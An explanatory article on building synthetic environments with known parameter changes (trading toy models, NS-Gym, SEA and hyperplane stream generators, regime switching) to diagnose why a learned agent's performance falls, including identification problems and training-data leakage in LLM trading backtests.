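# Synthetic test environments with known changes, and how they show why a learned agent failed

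## Agents, environments and the possible causes of a falling score

A synthetic test environment is a computer program that generates the world in which a learned agent acts. Its designers choose every parameter of that world, so they know what changed and when, and they can run the same world again without the change. Researchers have long used such programs to study data streams, where a learner classifies examples that arrive one after another. Their use is more recent in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, and researchers now build them for language models too. Their main use here is to diagnose why a system that did well starts to do badly, since the recorded data often fit several explanations equally well.

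Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto call the learner and decision maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. At each step the agent receives some description of the environment's state and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number. Anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, including a robot's motors and the calculation of its reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. A policy's score is the total or average reward the agent collects over a run.

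An environment has parameters that can change. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for building changing environments, uses the example of an agent that must cross a frozen lake. One parameter sets the probability that a step goes in the chosen direction. While that probability stays constant, the lake is in one regime. If the ice becomes more slippery one day and stays that way, that is a regime change. If it gets slightly more slippery every day, that is drift, though research on data streams also uses the word for sudden changes. A shock is a temporary change, such as when an hour of rain alters the ice, which then returns to its earlier state.

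The generator is the program that produces the synthetic world. Its record of parameters, hidden states and change times is the ground truth. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random draws, so anyone who uses the same seed can repeat a run exactly.

### A trader with one number to learn

A small trading problem shows how a score can fall. At each step the agent receives a signal x, a random number with mean 0 and variance v. It takes a position a = b·x, where b is the only number it has learned. The next return is r = βx + noise, where β is the signal strength set in the generator and the noise has mean 0 and is independent of x. The agent earns a·r − a²/2, the gain on the position minus a penalty for risk.

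Putting in the expressions for a and r gives

a·r − a²/2 = (bβ − b²/2)·x² + b·x·noise

The average of x² is v, because x has mean 0. The last term averages to zero, because the noise is independent of x. So the expected payoff per step is v(bβ − b²/2). Its slope in b is v(β − b), which is zero at b = β, where the payoff reaches its maximum of vβ²/2. With v = 1 and β = 1, the best agent earns 0.5 per step. An agent with b = 2 takes positions twice as large as the best agent's and earns nothing on average, and an agent with a larger b loses money.

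This is a simplified version of problems in the research literature. In *Deep Deterministic Portfolio Optimization*, Chaouki, Hardiman and colleagues (2020) modeled each return as the sum of a predictable part and noise, penalized the agent for risk and trading, and chose cases with a known best or nearly best policy. With a squared risk penalty and no trading cost, the best position is the predictable part divided by twice the risk weight. When that weight is one half, the rule is a = βx.

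Brini and Tantari (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Trading with Predictable Returns*, planted a known signal in a similar market. When a trading agent does badly on real prices, the returns may have been unpredictable or the algorithm may have been unable to learn. Planting a signal rules out the first explanation, and the same reasoning applies well beyond finance.

### What can bring the score down

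Suppose the agent has learned b = 1, which is correct, and has been earning 0.5 per step. Then its average drops.

A score may fall because conditions have changed. If β falls permanently from 1 to 0.4 at step 1,000, an agent still at b = 1 loses 0.1 per step, while a policy with b = 0.4 would earn 0.08. The signal is weaker but still useful, so the remedy is to estimate b again from data after the change. Other changes leave nothing to fix. If v drops by half and β stays at 1, the payoff halves to 0.25, but b = 1 is still the best choice. A temporary change can hurt an agent that adapts quickly. If β flips to −1 for twenty steps, an agent that stays at b = 1 loses 1.5 per step until β returns to 1. An agent that has meanwhile refitted itself to b = −1 loses 1.5 per step after β returns.

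Signal decay is slower, and refitting helps only for a while. If β shrinks by 1% at every step, it falls below half of b after 69 steps, and the agent begins to lose money. By step 300 even the best policy earns only about 0.001 per step, so the sensible remedy is to retire the signal and look for another. β moves in both this case and the last one, so the border between them is partly a matter of degree. In practice, they differ in how much the agent can still earn from the signal after β has moved.

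A third possibility is that the model was wrong from the start. The agent's policy is a straight line through zero. Suppose the true return averages x for signals between −1 and 1, but stays at 1 for signals above that range and −1 for signals below it. While the signals stay within the range, the line fits perfectly and the score does not reveal the error. But when the signal reaches x = 3, the agent takes a position of 3 and earns 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 on average, where a position of 1 would have earned 0.5. The relation between signal and return has not changed. The model is mis-specified, which means it cannot represent the true process however much data it gets. Adjusting b still gives a straight line, so someone has to rebuild the model.

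A score can also fall by chance, when neither the agent nor the environment has changed. Chaouki and colleagues trained some of their agents with noise ten times as large as the predictable part of the return. In the small trading problem, with noise of that size and normally distributed signals, the payoff of a single step has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 10. The average over 100 steps is then negative roughly three times in ten, even if the agent does everything right. The right response is to leave the agent as it is, or at most to collect more data.

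Chance also affects training. Chaouki and colleagues trained 16 agents that differed only in their seed. In the environment with squared cost and risk, the agents trained on noisy returns scored between 0.415 and 0.671, compared with 0.681 for the reference policy. Without the noise, the scores ranged from 0.655 to 0.677. A single agent from the noisy group would therefore have been poor evidence about the training method.

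Distinguishing random failures from a real change in the environment is an old problem. Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Beyond incremental processing*, illustrate it with weather. A low barometer reading sometimes means rain and sometimes doesn't, and for months after a volcanic eruption, previously good indicators of rain may become poor ones. When a forecast fails, the learner has to treat the failure either as noise or as the beginning of drift.

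Finally, the evaluation may be faulty. Suppose the signal has no predictive value (β = 0), but an error in the test data puts the next return in the signal's column. In the test, the agent sees the return it is meant to predict, settles on b = 1 and earns 0.5 per step. In live use, it loses 0.5 per step. The world did not change, and no signal decayed because there never was one. The remedy is to fix the test. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) uses simulated trading rules to check for faults of this kind, including rules that look ahead at future data, rules that trade on pure noise, and apparent winners picked from many candidates.

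These remedies are not interchangeable, so attribution, the assignment of a failure to its cause, is worth the effort. Suppose the agent in heavy noise has a bad run of 100 steps by chance, and its owner decides that conditions have changed and refits b on those steps. The new estimate has an error with a variance of about 1, as large as β itself, so the refit lowers the expected payoff of a working agent from 0.5 to about zero.

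The opposite mistake is to give up on a signal that is still there. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) describes a simulation with a strong planted signal. The model using that signal won 80 of 100 comparisons, but only 39 when the base level of the test data shifted and the signal stayed the same. Anyone who saw only the second result could easily conclude that there was no signal.

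### From data streams to language-model agents

In an early test with known changes, Schlimmer and Granger gave their learning program, STAGGER, a concept whose definition they replaced twice. The positive examples were first objects that were both red and squarish, then objects that were small or circular, and finally objects that were blue or green. Performance fell immediately after each switch, then recovered as the program found the new definition. Because the experimenters had set the switch times themselves, they knew why performance fell.

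The later SEA generator, which researchers still use, is named after the algorithm in Street and Kim's *A streaming ensemble algorithm (SEA) for large-scale classification* (2001). Its labels depend on whether the sum of two numbers passes a threshold, and the evaluator moves the threshold. Komorniczak (2026) points out in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* that the exact moments of change are unavailable in real data, so research on detecting drift relies almost entirely on synthetic streams. *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* (2026) uses an older generator to test recent models on a stream of invented loan applicants, in which the approval rule switches at examples 7,500, 15,000 and 22,500.

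In these streams the learner only labels what arrives, and its answers don't affect what comes next. In reinforcement learning the agent's actions do affect what comes next, and diagnostic work there began by testing the agent's abilities. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019; final version 2020) presented bsuite, a set of small experiments that each test one ability and grow steadily harder. In one experiment, the agent sees a single bit at the start and must act on it many steps later. An agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, did well up to 30 steps and guessed at random beyond that. The cause was easy to find because its training procedure had passed corrections back through only 30 steps.

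*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) does the same for agents that learn from human demonstrations or preferences. Two of its tasks have opposite rewards. The agent earns +1 per step in the first, so it should prolong the episode, and −1 per step in the second, so it should end the episode at once. Two implementations of a popular imitation method matched the expert on the first task but did worse than random on the second, because they had a built-in bias towards long episodes. If they had been tested only on the first task, this bias would have been mistaken for skill.

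Most of these worlds stay fixed while the agent acts, so the suites can expose a flaw in an agent but are of little use for studying change over time. NS-Gym added planted changes by letting the user set when and how each parameter varies and whether the agent is told. Keplinger and colleagues describe it as the first simulation toolkit designed for changing decision problems of this kind. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, generate the best policy along with the world, so they can measure the agent's shortfall exactly at every step. Their criticism that DERAIL leaves the best policy opaque seems harsh, since Freire and colleagues computed expert policies for its small discrete tasks and scaled every score between those of a random policy and an optimal one.

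Most of the other environments of 2026 are for language-model agents, and several introduce changes into longer, more realistic tasks. *SentinelBench* (2026) tests agents that watch websites for events, using synthetic copies of sites that the evaluator can pause, script and replay. *TRACE* (2026) inserts faults into recordings of household tasks and labels each fault by its source, such as the world, the agent's perception or a human who overrides the agent. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) makes changes just before selected tasks without announcing them, but the agent can detect them with its tools.

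*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that must work out a hidden rule, and compares their scores when the rule changes partway through without warning with their scores when it stays the same. Only a synthetic environment allows this comparison. Across eight language models, removing the change raised the score by an average of 6.2 points, on a scale where random choice gets 0 and perfect play gets 100. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points. The weakest models gained less than one point because they had barely learned the first rule and had little to lose when it changed.

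## Why recorded data can fit several explanations

Each remedy in the trading example suits one cause, and the cause was known in advance. An owner who has only the agent's record must infer the cause from it, which is sometimes impossible no matter how much data the record contains.

Economists call this an identification problem. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) asks whether someone who knew the full distribution behind the data would know the quantity of interest. A quantity is identifiable if different values of it always produce different distributions of observable data. If two values produce the same distribution, collecting more data can't distinguish them, because it only improves the estimate of that distribution. Chance variation is a separate problem, and its effect shrinks as the record grows.

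The textbook case is supply and demand. In 1915 Philip Wright examined an apparent demand curve for pig iron that sloped upward, as if buyers wanted more iron when it cost more. According to Lewbel, Wright explained that demand had been shifting, so the recorded sales had traced out the supply curve. The prices and quantities were correct, but they were not enough to tell which curve they belonged to.

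Dufour and Hsiao (2008) define the problem formally in *identification*, an entry in a dictionary of economics. Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution of the data, and a model is identifiable if no two distinct explanations in it are observationally equivalent. Even when a model is not identifiable, a single quantity in it can be, as long as any two equivalent explanations give it the same value.

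### Two worlds with the same record

The small trading problem is enough to prove a failure of identifiability. The signal x again has variance 1, but the agent has now learned b = 0.9, so its position is 0.9x, which is the best choice at first. Its score then drops, and either of two generators could have produced the drop.

In world A, the return is r = βx + noise. At the change, β falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the noise variance rises from 1.09 to 1.25.

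In world B the return is r = 0.5x + 0.5w + noise, where the noise always has variance 1. The variable w also has mean 0 and variance 1, but it is hidden from the agent and missing from the record. The rule for returns never changes, but the correlation between x and w falls from 0.8 to 0.

All variables are normally distributed, the noise is independent of x and w, and each step is independent of the others. While the correlation in world B is 0.8, w averages 0.8x for a given x, so the average return is 0.5x + 0.5·0.8x = 0.9x. The part of w that x does not predict has variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which raises the variance of the apparent noise by 0.25·0.36 = 0.09, from 1 to 1.09. Once the correlation is 0, the average return is 0.5x, and w adds its full 0.25 to the noise variance, raising it to 1.25. World A has the same average returns and noise variances before and after its change.

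The joint distribution of two normal variables with mean 0 depends only on their variances and covariance, so comparing these completes the proof.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of x, both worlds | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance of x and r, both worlds | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Variance of r in world A | 0.81 + 1.09 = 1.90 | 0.25 + 1.25 = 1.50 |
| Variance of r in world B | 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.40 + 1 = 1.90 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.50 |

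The distributions match in both periods, so no statistical test on x and r can distinguish the worlds, however long the record is. The agent can't distinguish them by experimenting either, because its position has no effect on returns.

The agent's payoff is also the same in both worlds. With b = 0.9, it earns 0.405 per step before the change and 0.045 after it. Refitting b to 0.5 raises this to 0.125, the most any agent can earn from x alone. But in world B, an owner who finds w and adds it can use the position 0.5x + 0.5w. The predictable part of the return then has variance 0.5, and the best payoff is half of that, 0.25, double the best payoff from x alone. In world A, w is unrelated to returns, so searching for a missing variable is wasted effort and the best payoff stays at 0.125.

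World A is a case of changed conditions. In world B, the model was wrong from the start because it left out w, for which x had served as a proxy. Before the change, this omission reduced the agent's earnings only slightly, to 0.405 from the 0.45 it would have earned with both variables.

The problem arises with any distribution, and the normal distribution keeps the arithmetic short. For any world with an unseen variable, one can construct another without that variable, in which each value of x has the same distribution of returns as in the first.

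Some decisions don't require knowing the cause, though. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) applies the older definition to benchmark data, under which a value is identified if every explanation that fits the data gives the same value. Refitting b is worth the same in worlds A and B, so the owner can go ahead and refit it. Only the value of looking for w remains unknown.

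### Equal losses from different causes

World B relied on a hidden variable. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with no hidden variables where the change in the loss still has more than one possible explanation. A model predicts Y as φX, where φ is a fixed number, and its loss is the average squared error.

In the first process, Y comes first, with mean μ₁ and variance 1, and X equals Y plus noise of variance 1. For example, Y might be the severity of an illness and X a blood reading that the illness raises. In the second process, X comes first, with the same mean and variance, and Y equals X plus noise. Here X might be exposure to a toxin and Y the harm it does. In both processes, the mean of the first variable then changes from μ₁ to μ₂, and the rest of the process stays the same.

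With a mean of μ, the loss works out as

first process: (1 − φ)²(μ² + 1) + φ²

second process: (1 − φ)²(μ² + 1) + 1

Only the term with μ² changes, so the loss rises by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in both processes. If φ is 0.5 and the mean moves from 0 to 2, the loss rises by 1. The cause is a change in Y (sicker patients) in the first process and a change in X (more exposure) in the second. Zhang and colleagues conclude that assigning the loss correctly requires some knowledge of how the data arise.

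An evaluator who knows that only one mechanism changed can use data from both periods to tell the two processes apart. The evaluator fits one line for predicting X from Y and another for predicting Y from X in each period, then checks which line stays the same. In the first process, the best line for predicting X from Y is X = Y in both periods. The best line for predicting Y from X is Y = X/2 + μ/2, and its intercept moves from 0 to 1 when the mean μ moves from 0 to 2. In the second process, the line for predicting Y from X stays the same and the other line moves. Data from a single period would not be enough, because either direction fits it.

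The same idea gets part of the way with worlds A and B. World A needs two parameters to move at once, by matching amounts. If only one parameter can move, a weaker slope in world A would leave the noise variance at 1.09, so a recorded rise to 1.25 rules that world out. (The evaluator needs about 860 steps in each period before the rise is twice its standard error.)

But this test cannot separate another pair of worlds. In one, the slope falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the noise stays the same. In the other, r = 0.7x + 0.25w + noise, and the correlation between x and w changes from 0.8 to −0.8. The slope on x is then 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 before the change and 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 after it, while w adds 0.0225 to the apparent noise variance in both periods. With suitable noise in the first world, the two records are identical, even though only one parameter changes in each world. Assuming a single change therefore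 helps only if the evaluator also knows which changes are possible.

Zhang and colleagues use Shapley values to divide a loss among causes. Their method requires a known causal graph (a diagram of which variables affect which), a record of every variable in the graph, and mechanisms that shift independently. World B does not meet the second requirement because w was not recorded.

### Published stock strategies

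Finance has a large body of real data with the same difficulty. In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) rebuilt 72 stock-trading strategies from academic journals, using US data from 1963 to 2014. Each strategy ranks companies by some characteristic, buys those at one end of the ranking and bets against those at the other. They measured success by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns.

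Falck and colleagues dropped twelve strategies that had a Sharpe ratio below 0.3 even in the period their inventors had studied. For the other 60, the ratio was on average 43% lower after publication.

There are two main explanations. One is overfitting, where researchers tried many rules and published those that looked good, so part of the original success was luck. The other is arbitrage, where people read the paper and traded on the rule until much of the profit was gone. In the small trading problem, either β was never as large as the published estimate, or it was and then fell. The distinction matters in practice because an investor with a secret strategy has much less to fear from arbitrage than from overfitting.

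The best single predictor of the decline was the year of publication, which explained 30% of the variance across strategies. Each later year added about 5 percentage points to the loss. Both explanations predict this pattern. According to Rej's slides of the same title (2021), later researchers may have overfitted more because the easy discoveries were gone and they had to search harder, or money may have moved into published strategies faster in recent years. Rej says it is unclear which is responsible.

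Falck and colleagues therefore added variables that could distinguish between the explanations. For overfitting, they counted the operations in each strategy's formula. They also measured how much the strategy's original Sharpe ratio varied when they left out a random tenth of the stocks, and how much it changed when they removed the most influential 0.1% of observations. These three variables explained another 15% of the variance. For arbitrage, they used features such as the size of the companies traded, since large companies' shares are easier to trade in bulk. Some of these features predicted the decline, but they added very little once the other variables were included.

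That favors overfitting, though not decisively. The variance explained by publication year could still come from either cause, and more than half of the total variance is unexplained.

Results from foreign stock markets fit both overfitting and arbitrage. The strategies were developed on US data, and their Sharpe ratios abroad were 25% to 50% lower than in the original US samples, after an adjustment for the smaller number of stocks. Overfitting could explain the drop, but arbitrage could too, because the foreign data begin between 1996 and 2007, when many of the strategies were already public.

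### What a language model already knows

Historical tests can also overstate a language model's trading skill. If a test uses prices from before the model's training cutoff (the date of its latest training text), the model may have been trained on text about what happened next. It can then do well in the test and lose its advantage in live trading, even though the market has not changed and the model never had any skill.

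*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents on GPT-4o, a model with a training cutoff of October 2023. It compared their Sharpe ratios in the middle two quarters of 2021 with those in the last two quarters of 2024. The smallest fall was 51.48%, for QuantAgent, and the largest was 62.23%, for FinCON. This range is widely repeated, including in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents.

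Li and colleagues chose two periods in which the market rose by nearly the same amount, 13.79% and 13.35%. The comparison is weaker than these figures suggest, because markets with equal gains can differ in volatility, in which stocks lead, and in how well news predicts prices. Even without leakage, an agent whose method suited 2021 could have done worse in 2024. Leakage is therefore only one possible cause of the fall in performance between the two periods.

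Li and colleagues looked for more direct evidence. They altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing earnings reports or replacing prices with random walks, and between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. An agent that recites history would produce this result, but so would one that makes little use of its inputs for some other reason. They also asked GPT-4o and two other models 2,000 questions about past markets, and average accuracy was above 85% on every type of question.

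The models do remember past stock moves, but this memory may not make them money. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day stretches of 2022, and gave it no data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. For dates after its training cutoff, the correlation was only 0.25. Yet the model did not profit from this memory when it traded through 2022.

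A cleaner test keeps the task fixed and changes the model's training text. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models trained without later text to versions trained with it. In three pairs, the later text raised the Sharpe ratio from 3.37 to 3.52, from 3.20 to 3.65, and from 0.86 to 1.46. Removing it would therefore lower the ratio by 4%, 12% and 41%. A fourth model showed no such pattern. These models rank stocks and don't run a full trading agent, so the results don't refute the 51% to 62% figure, but they are a reason to doubt that leakage accounts for all of it.

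The test data can also leak future information. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a stock for a day after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. When he matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When he let the rule see each headline only after its publication and trade at the next opening, it lost 0.067% per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines that had appeared after the market closed. This leak was easier to trace than one from a model's memory because the headlines had time stamps.

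The usual check for leaked memory is to compare a model's scores before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026) prove in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check cannot work by itself. A model's legitimate knowledge is freshest near the cutoff and gradually becomes outdated, so its scores can get worse over time even without leakage. The paper measures a forecast's loss as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which lies between 0 and 1. Before the cutoff, the observed loss is the loss the model would have had without leakage minus the reduction due to leakage, and those two quantities cannot be observed separately. If the observed loss is 0.15, the loss without leakage could be anywhere from 0.15 to 1, and leakage could have reduced it by anything from 0 to 0.85. Adding more questions would not narrow the range.

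They also show the check failing in practice. They tested five leading models only on questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier ones, which is the pattern an auditor would take for leakage.

### When real data do identify the cause

Researchers can still identify causes from real data. Lewbel points out that identification always requires a model, meaning assumptions about how the data arise, even in experiments. The practical difficulty is finding assumptions that are strong enough to separate the explanations and still believable. Recording w would separate worlds A and B. Finance researchers have found at least two other ways to separate competing explanations.

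Timing can help separate overfitting from the effect of other traders learning a strategy. Overfitting should lower a strategy's returns as soon as the researchers' data end, but outsiders can't trade on a paper before they have read it. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff studied 97 predictors of stock returns. Compared with the original sample, returns were 26% lower between the end of that sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. They treat the 26% as an upper limit on overfitting and attribute the other 32 percentage points to traders who had learned from the publications. This assumes that nothing else lowered returns in the later period.

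McLean and Pontiff found a larger role for arbitrage than Falck and colleagues did, but the two studies don't necessarily conflict. McLean and Pontiff estimated the average decline, while Falck and colleagues explained why some strategies declined more than others. If traders had removed a third of the profit from every strategy, arbitrage would account for much of the average decline but none of the differences between strategies.

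The other way is a natural experiment, in which someone outside the study changes one factor for some cases and not for others. US regulators relaxed the limits on short selling, which is betting that a stock will fall, for a nearly random set of stocks. Chu, Hirshleifer and Ma (2020), in *The Causal Effect of Limits to Arbitrage on Asset Pricing Anomalies*, followed 11 known strategies through this program. The program lowered their combined return by 0.72 percentage points per month. Overfitting can't explain that, because luck in the original research would affect stocks with and without the relaxed limits alike, so arbitrage is a real cause. How much of the decline after publication it accounts for remains open, because the program was unrelated to publication.

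Zhang and Stadie measure leakage in language models by looking for a sudden jump in the loss at the model's cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should fade smoothly, while memorized outcomes stop at the cutoff. Another method is to subtract the change in a second model whose knowledge is equally fresh but which cannot have seen the outcomes. With these methods, they found a jump for GPT-5.5 at its cutoff in December 2025, but no significant leakage in five models whose scores had looked suspicious under the usual check.

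The jump method depends on the date being right, to within about a month for GPT-5.5. Ren and colleagues describe an audit of six models from 2026 whose real cutoffs were three to six months earlier than their makers had stated. Zhang and Stadie repeated the GPT-5.5 analysis with other dates, and most of the results fit December 2025.

Some cases will still be unresolved, and studies can plan for them. *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026) set out three possible verdicts before looking at the results. If a model's advantage fell after the cutoff while a placebo comparison stayed stable, the verdict would be leakage. If the advantage was small from the start and did not fall, there would be no edge for leakage to explain. If the placebo comparison fell as much as the advantage, the cause would be unidentified.

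Zhang and Stadie also tested the jump method on leakage they had planted. They trained two copies of a language model on the same text, including documents about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. The true benefit of the leak averaged 0.024 per question, but the jump method estimated 0.052, an error nobody would have noticed on a commercial model. The estimate was too high partly because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no". The copy trained on the outcomes learned to lean toward "no" in general, which made its forecasts worse after the cutoff and the jump larger.

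## Building an environment whose changes are known

The records of worlds A and B are identical, but their programmer knows which is which because β, the hidden variable w and the time of the change are all settings in the program. Most generators consist of the same few parts, and an evaluator who keeps those parts separate can remove one change without changing the rest of the world.

### The parts of a generator

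The base process is the world as it would run if nothing changed. In the trading problem, it is r = βx + noise, with β fixed at 1. To change it, the evaluator needs a parameter to adjust, a schedule for when to adjust it and a rule for how. For a fall in β from 1 to 0.4 at step 1,000, the parameter is β, the schedule is "once, at step 1,000" and the rule is "multiply by 0.4". If the schedule and the rule are coded separately, the evaluator can try the same fall at another time, or a smaller fall at the same time.

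Switching off one change can also alter the rest of the run if the signals, the noise and the changes all take their random numbers from the same list. The seed determines this list, and the program takes numbers from it in order. Suppose a twenty-step shock needs an extra number at every step to set its size. When the evaluator switches the shock off, the program uses twenty fewer numbers, so every later signal and noise term comes from a different place on the list.

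The evaluator can give the signals, the noise, the changes and the agent's own random choices each a separate list of random numbers, called a random stream. Switching off a shock then leaves every signal and noise term the same, so the evaluator has paired runs that differ only in the shock.

Not all software works this way. *skmultiflow.data.SEAGenerator*, from the Python data-stream library scikit-multiflow, takes a single seed. For each example, it draws three random numbers and works out the label. If the user has asked for noise, it draws another number to decide whether to flip the label. Because all these draws come from the same random sequence, turning on noise changes the examples themselves from the second one onward. CapyMOA, a newer library, has one seed for the examples and another for each drift.

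Separate streams can still produce the same data if they start from the same seed. In scikit-multiflow, *skmultiflow.data.ConceptDriftStream* joins an old stream to a new one, and by default both are loan-application generators with seed 112. If the new generator starts from the beginning of its sequence at the change, the learner sees the same applicants again under a different approval rule.

The evaluator also decides what the agent sees. In *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) built a task in which the agent must pick up the correct one of two boxes. The boxes swap roles at fixed times but keep their colors, so the agent sees the same thing before and after a swap, and only the reward reveals it. In their version of a lunar-landing task, the target switches between two pads. The observations don't include the target, but the agent also earns small rewards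 for approaching it, so it detects a switch fairly quickly. An evaluator who wants to hide a change has to check the rewards as well as the observations.

The last part is the log of the ground truth, which the agent never sees. Recording the exact change times is especially important when the changes are random. In the landing task, the target switches about eight times per million steps, but the number varies from run to run, so Störck and colleagues saved the exact step of each switch with their results.

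High accuracy doesn't show that a drift detector found the changes. Komorniczak cites a study by Albert Bifet in which rebuilding a classifier at fixed intervals gave better accuracy than any of the drift detectors Bifet tested. To check whether a detector found the changes, the evaluator has to compare its alarms with a log of the true change times.

### How NS-Gym arranges the parts

NS-Gym adds changes to the environments in Gymnasium, a widely used library of standard tasks for reinforcement learning. Keplinger and colleagues write the world as a transition function P(s′ | s, a, θ), the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. The symbol θ stands for the adjustable parameters, and it follows its own rule:

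θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, t)

The rule f consists of a scheduler, which returns true or false at each step, and an update function, which changes the parameter whenever the scheduler returns true. The built-in schedulers can trigger a change at every step, at regular intervals or at random. The update functions include fixed increments and random walks, and some limit how far a parameter can move.

The standard example is CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. It earns 1 point for every step the pole stays up. Shortened slightly, the setup in the NS-Gym documentation is:

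```
env = gym.make("CartPole-v1")

every_step  = ContinuousScheduler()
every_third = PeriodicScheduler(period=3)

tunable_params = {
    "masspole": IncrementUpdate(every_step, k=0.1),
    "gravity":  RandomWalk(every_third),
}

ns_env = NSClassicControlWrapper(env, tunable_params,
                                 change_notification=True)
```

The pole starts with a mass of 0.1 units and gains another 0.1 at every step, so its mass doubles after one step and is eleven times the original after ten. Gravity changes by a random amount at every third step.

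The setting `change_notification=True` controls how much the agent learns about the changes. NS-Gym offers three kinds of notice:

| Notice | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Basic | A flag for each parameter that has changed |
| Detailed | The flag and the size of the change |
| Environment model | A copy of the world for planning. With basic notice it has the original parameters, and with detailed notice it has the current ones |

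The evaluator can also give no notice. The distinction between basic and detailed notice reflects real systems, where a monitor may detect that something is wrong without measuring what. With basic notice, the size of each change is listed as 0.0 by default. In the documentation's sample output, for example, the flags mark both mass and gravity as changed, but the size of each change is 0.0. An agent that took these zeros literally would be misinformed about the size of the changes.

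The copy matters for agents that plan, which try out sequences of actions in a model before they act. The copy's parameters are frozen, so the agent can search through it without discovering what will happen next in the real environment. The agent also trains in a stationary version and faces the changing environment only in the test. In the CartPole example the agent has basic notice, so it learns at every step that the pole has changed, but it keeps planning with a pole of mass 0.1. Although the script requests a new copy after every step, by the rule in the table that copy still contains the original pole.

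### Two classic stream generators

The SEA generator is simple enough to work out the size of each change by hand. Each example has three numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃, which are uniformly distributed between 0 and 10. The label is

y = 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≤ θ, and y = 0 otherwise.

The third number is irrelevant. The four standard values of θ are 8, 9, 7 and 9.5.

The points (x₁, x₂) fill a square of area 100, and those with a sum of at most θ fill a triangle of area θ²/2. The share of examples with label 1 is θ²/200, so the four thresholds give 32%, 40.5%, 24.5% and 45.1%. When θ moves from 8 to 9, the label changes for 8.5% of examples. Without label noise, a classifier that had learned the old threshold perfectly would drop to 91.5% accuracy. The next two moves change 16% and 20.6% of the labels.

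The log should contain the threshold itself, because programs number the four rules differently. Rule 2 has a threshold of 7 in scikit-multiflow, which counts from 0, and 9 in MOA, an older Java program that counts from 1.

A change in SEA can also be spread over time. In an example from MOA's *Tutorial 5*, the stream moves from rule 3 to rule 2 in a transition centered on example 50,000 with a width of 20,000. The probability that example t follows the new rule is

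f(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(t − p)/w))

where p is the center and w the width, as scikit-multiflow gives it. This probability is 12% at example 40,000, 50% at 50,000 and 88% at 60,000, so about one example in eight already follows the new rule at the nominal start of the transition. But each example follows either the old threshold of 7 or the new one of 9, and the threshold never passes through 8.

In the rotating hyperplane, the rule itself moves. Each example has d numbers between 0 and 1, and its label is positive if

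w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d > w₀, with w₀ = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_d)/2.

The weights w₁ to w_d define a flat boundary through the space of examples, and changing them tilts it. Assis, Barddal and Enembreck (2026) used ten dimensions in *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift and ensemble learning*. At each step, their generator changes one randomly chosen weight by an amount proportional to a speed σ, then rescales all the weights. They set σ to 0.0001, 0.001 or 0.01. A rotating-hyperplane dataset on OpenML, a public repository, adds a 10% chance that the direction of change reverses and flips 5% of the labels at random.

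The factor of one half in w₀ keeps the classes balanced. Each xᵢ is as likely to be above 0.5 as below it, so the weighted sum is equally likely to fall on either side of half the total weight. scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.data.HyperplaneGenerator* prints the formula without the half. Under that formula, with positive weights and no xᵢ above 1, the weighted sum could never exceed w₀, so every label would be negative. Counting the labels before testing any agent would catch this kind of mistake.

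### Regimes that switch at random

Instead of choosing the change times, the evaluator can leave them to a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. For the trading problem, a regime-switching return series is

rₜ = β(kₜ)·xₜ + σ(kₜ)·εₜ

P(kₜ₊₁ = j | kₜ = i) = pᵢⱼ

Here kₜ is the regime at step t, εₜ is noise with variance 1, and σ(kₜ) scales the noise in that regime. The number pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from regime i to regime j in one step. A version common in finance replaces β(kₜ)·xₜ with an average return for each regime, for example to represent calm and turbulent markets.

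A regime that continues with probability pᵢᵢ at each step lasts 1/(1 − pᵢᵢ) steps on average. Suppose β is 1 in a strong regime that continues with probability 0.999, and 0.4 in a weak regime that continues with probability 0.998. The regimes then last 1,000 and 500 steps on average, and the market spends two thirds of its time in the strong one. An agent can't predict a switch by counting steps, because the chance of a switch doesn't depend on how long the regime has lasted.

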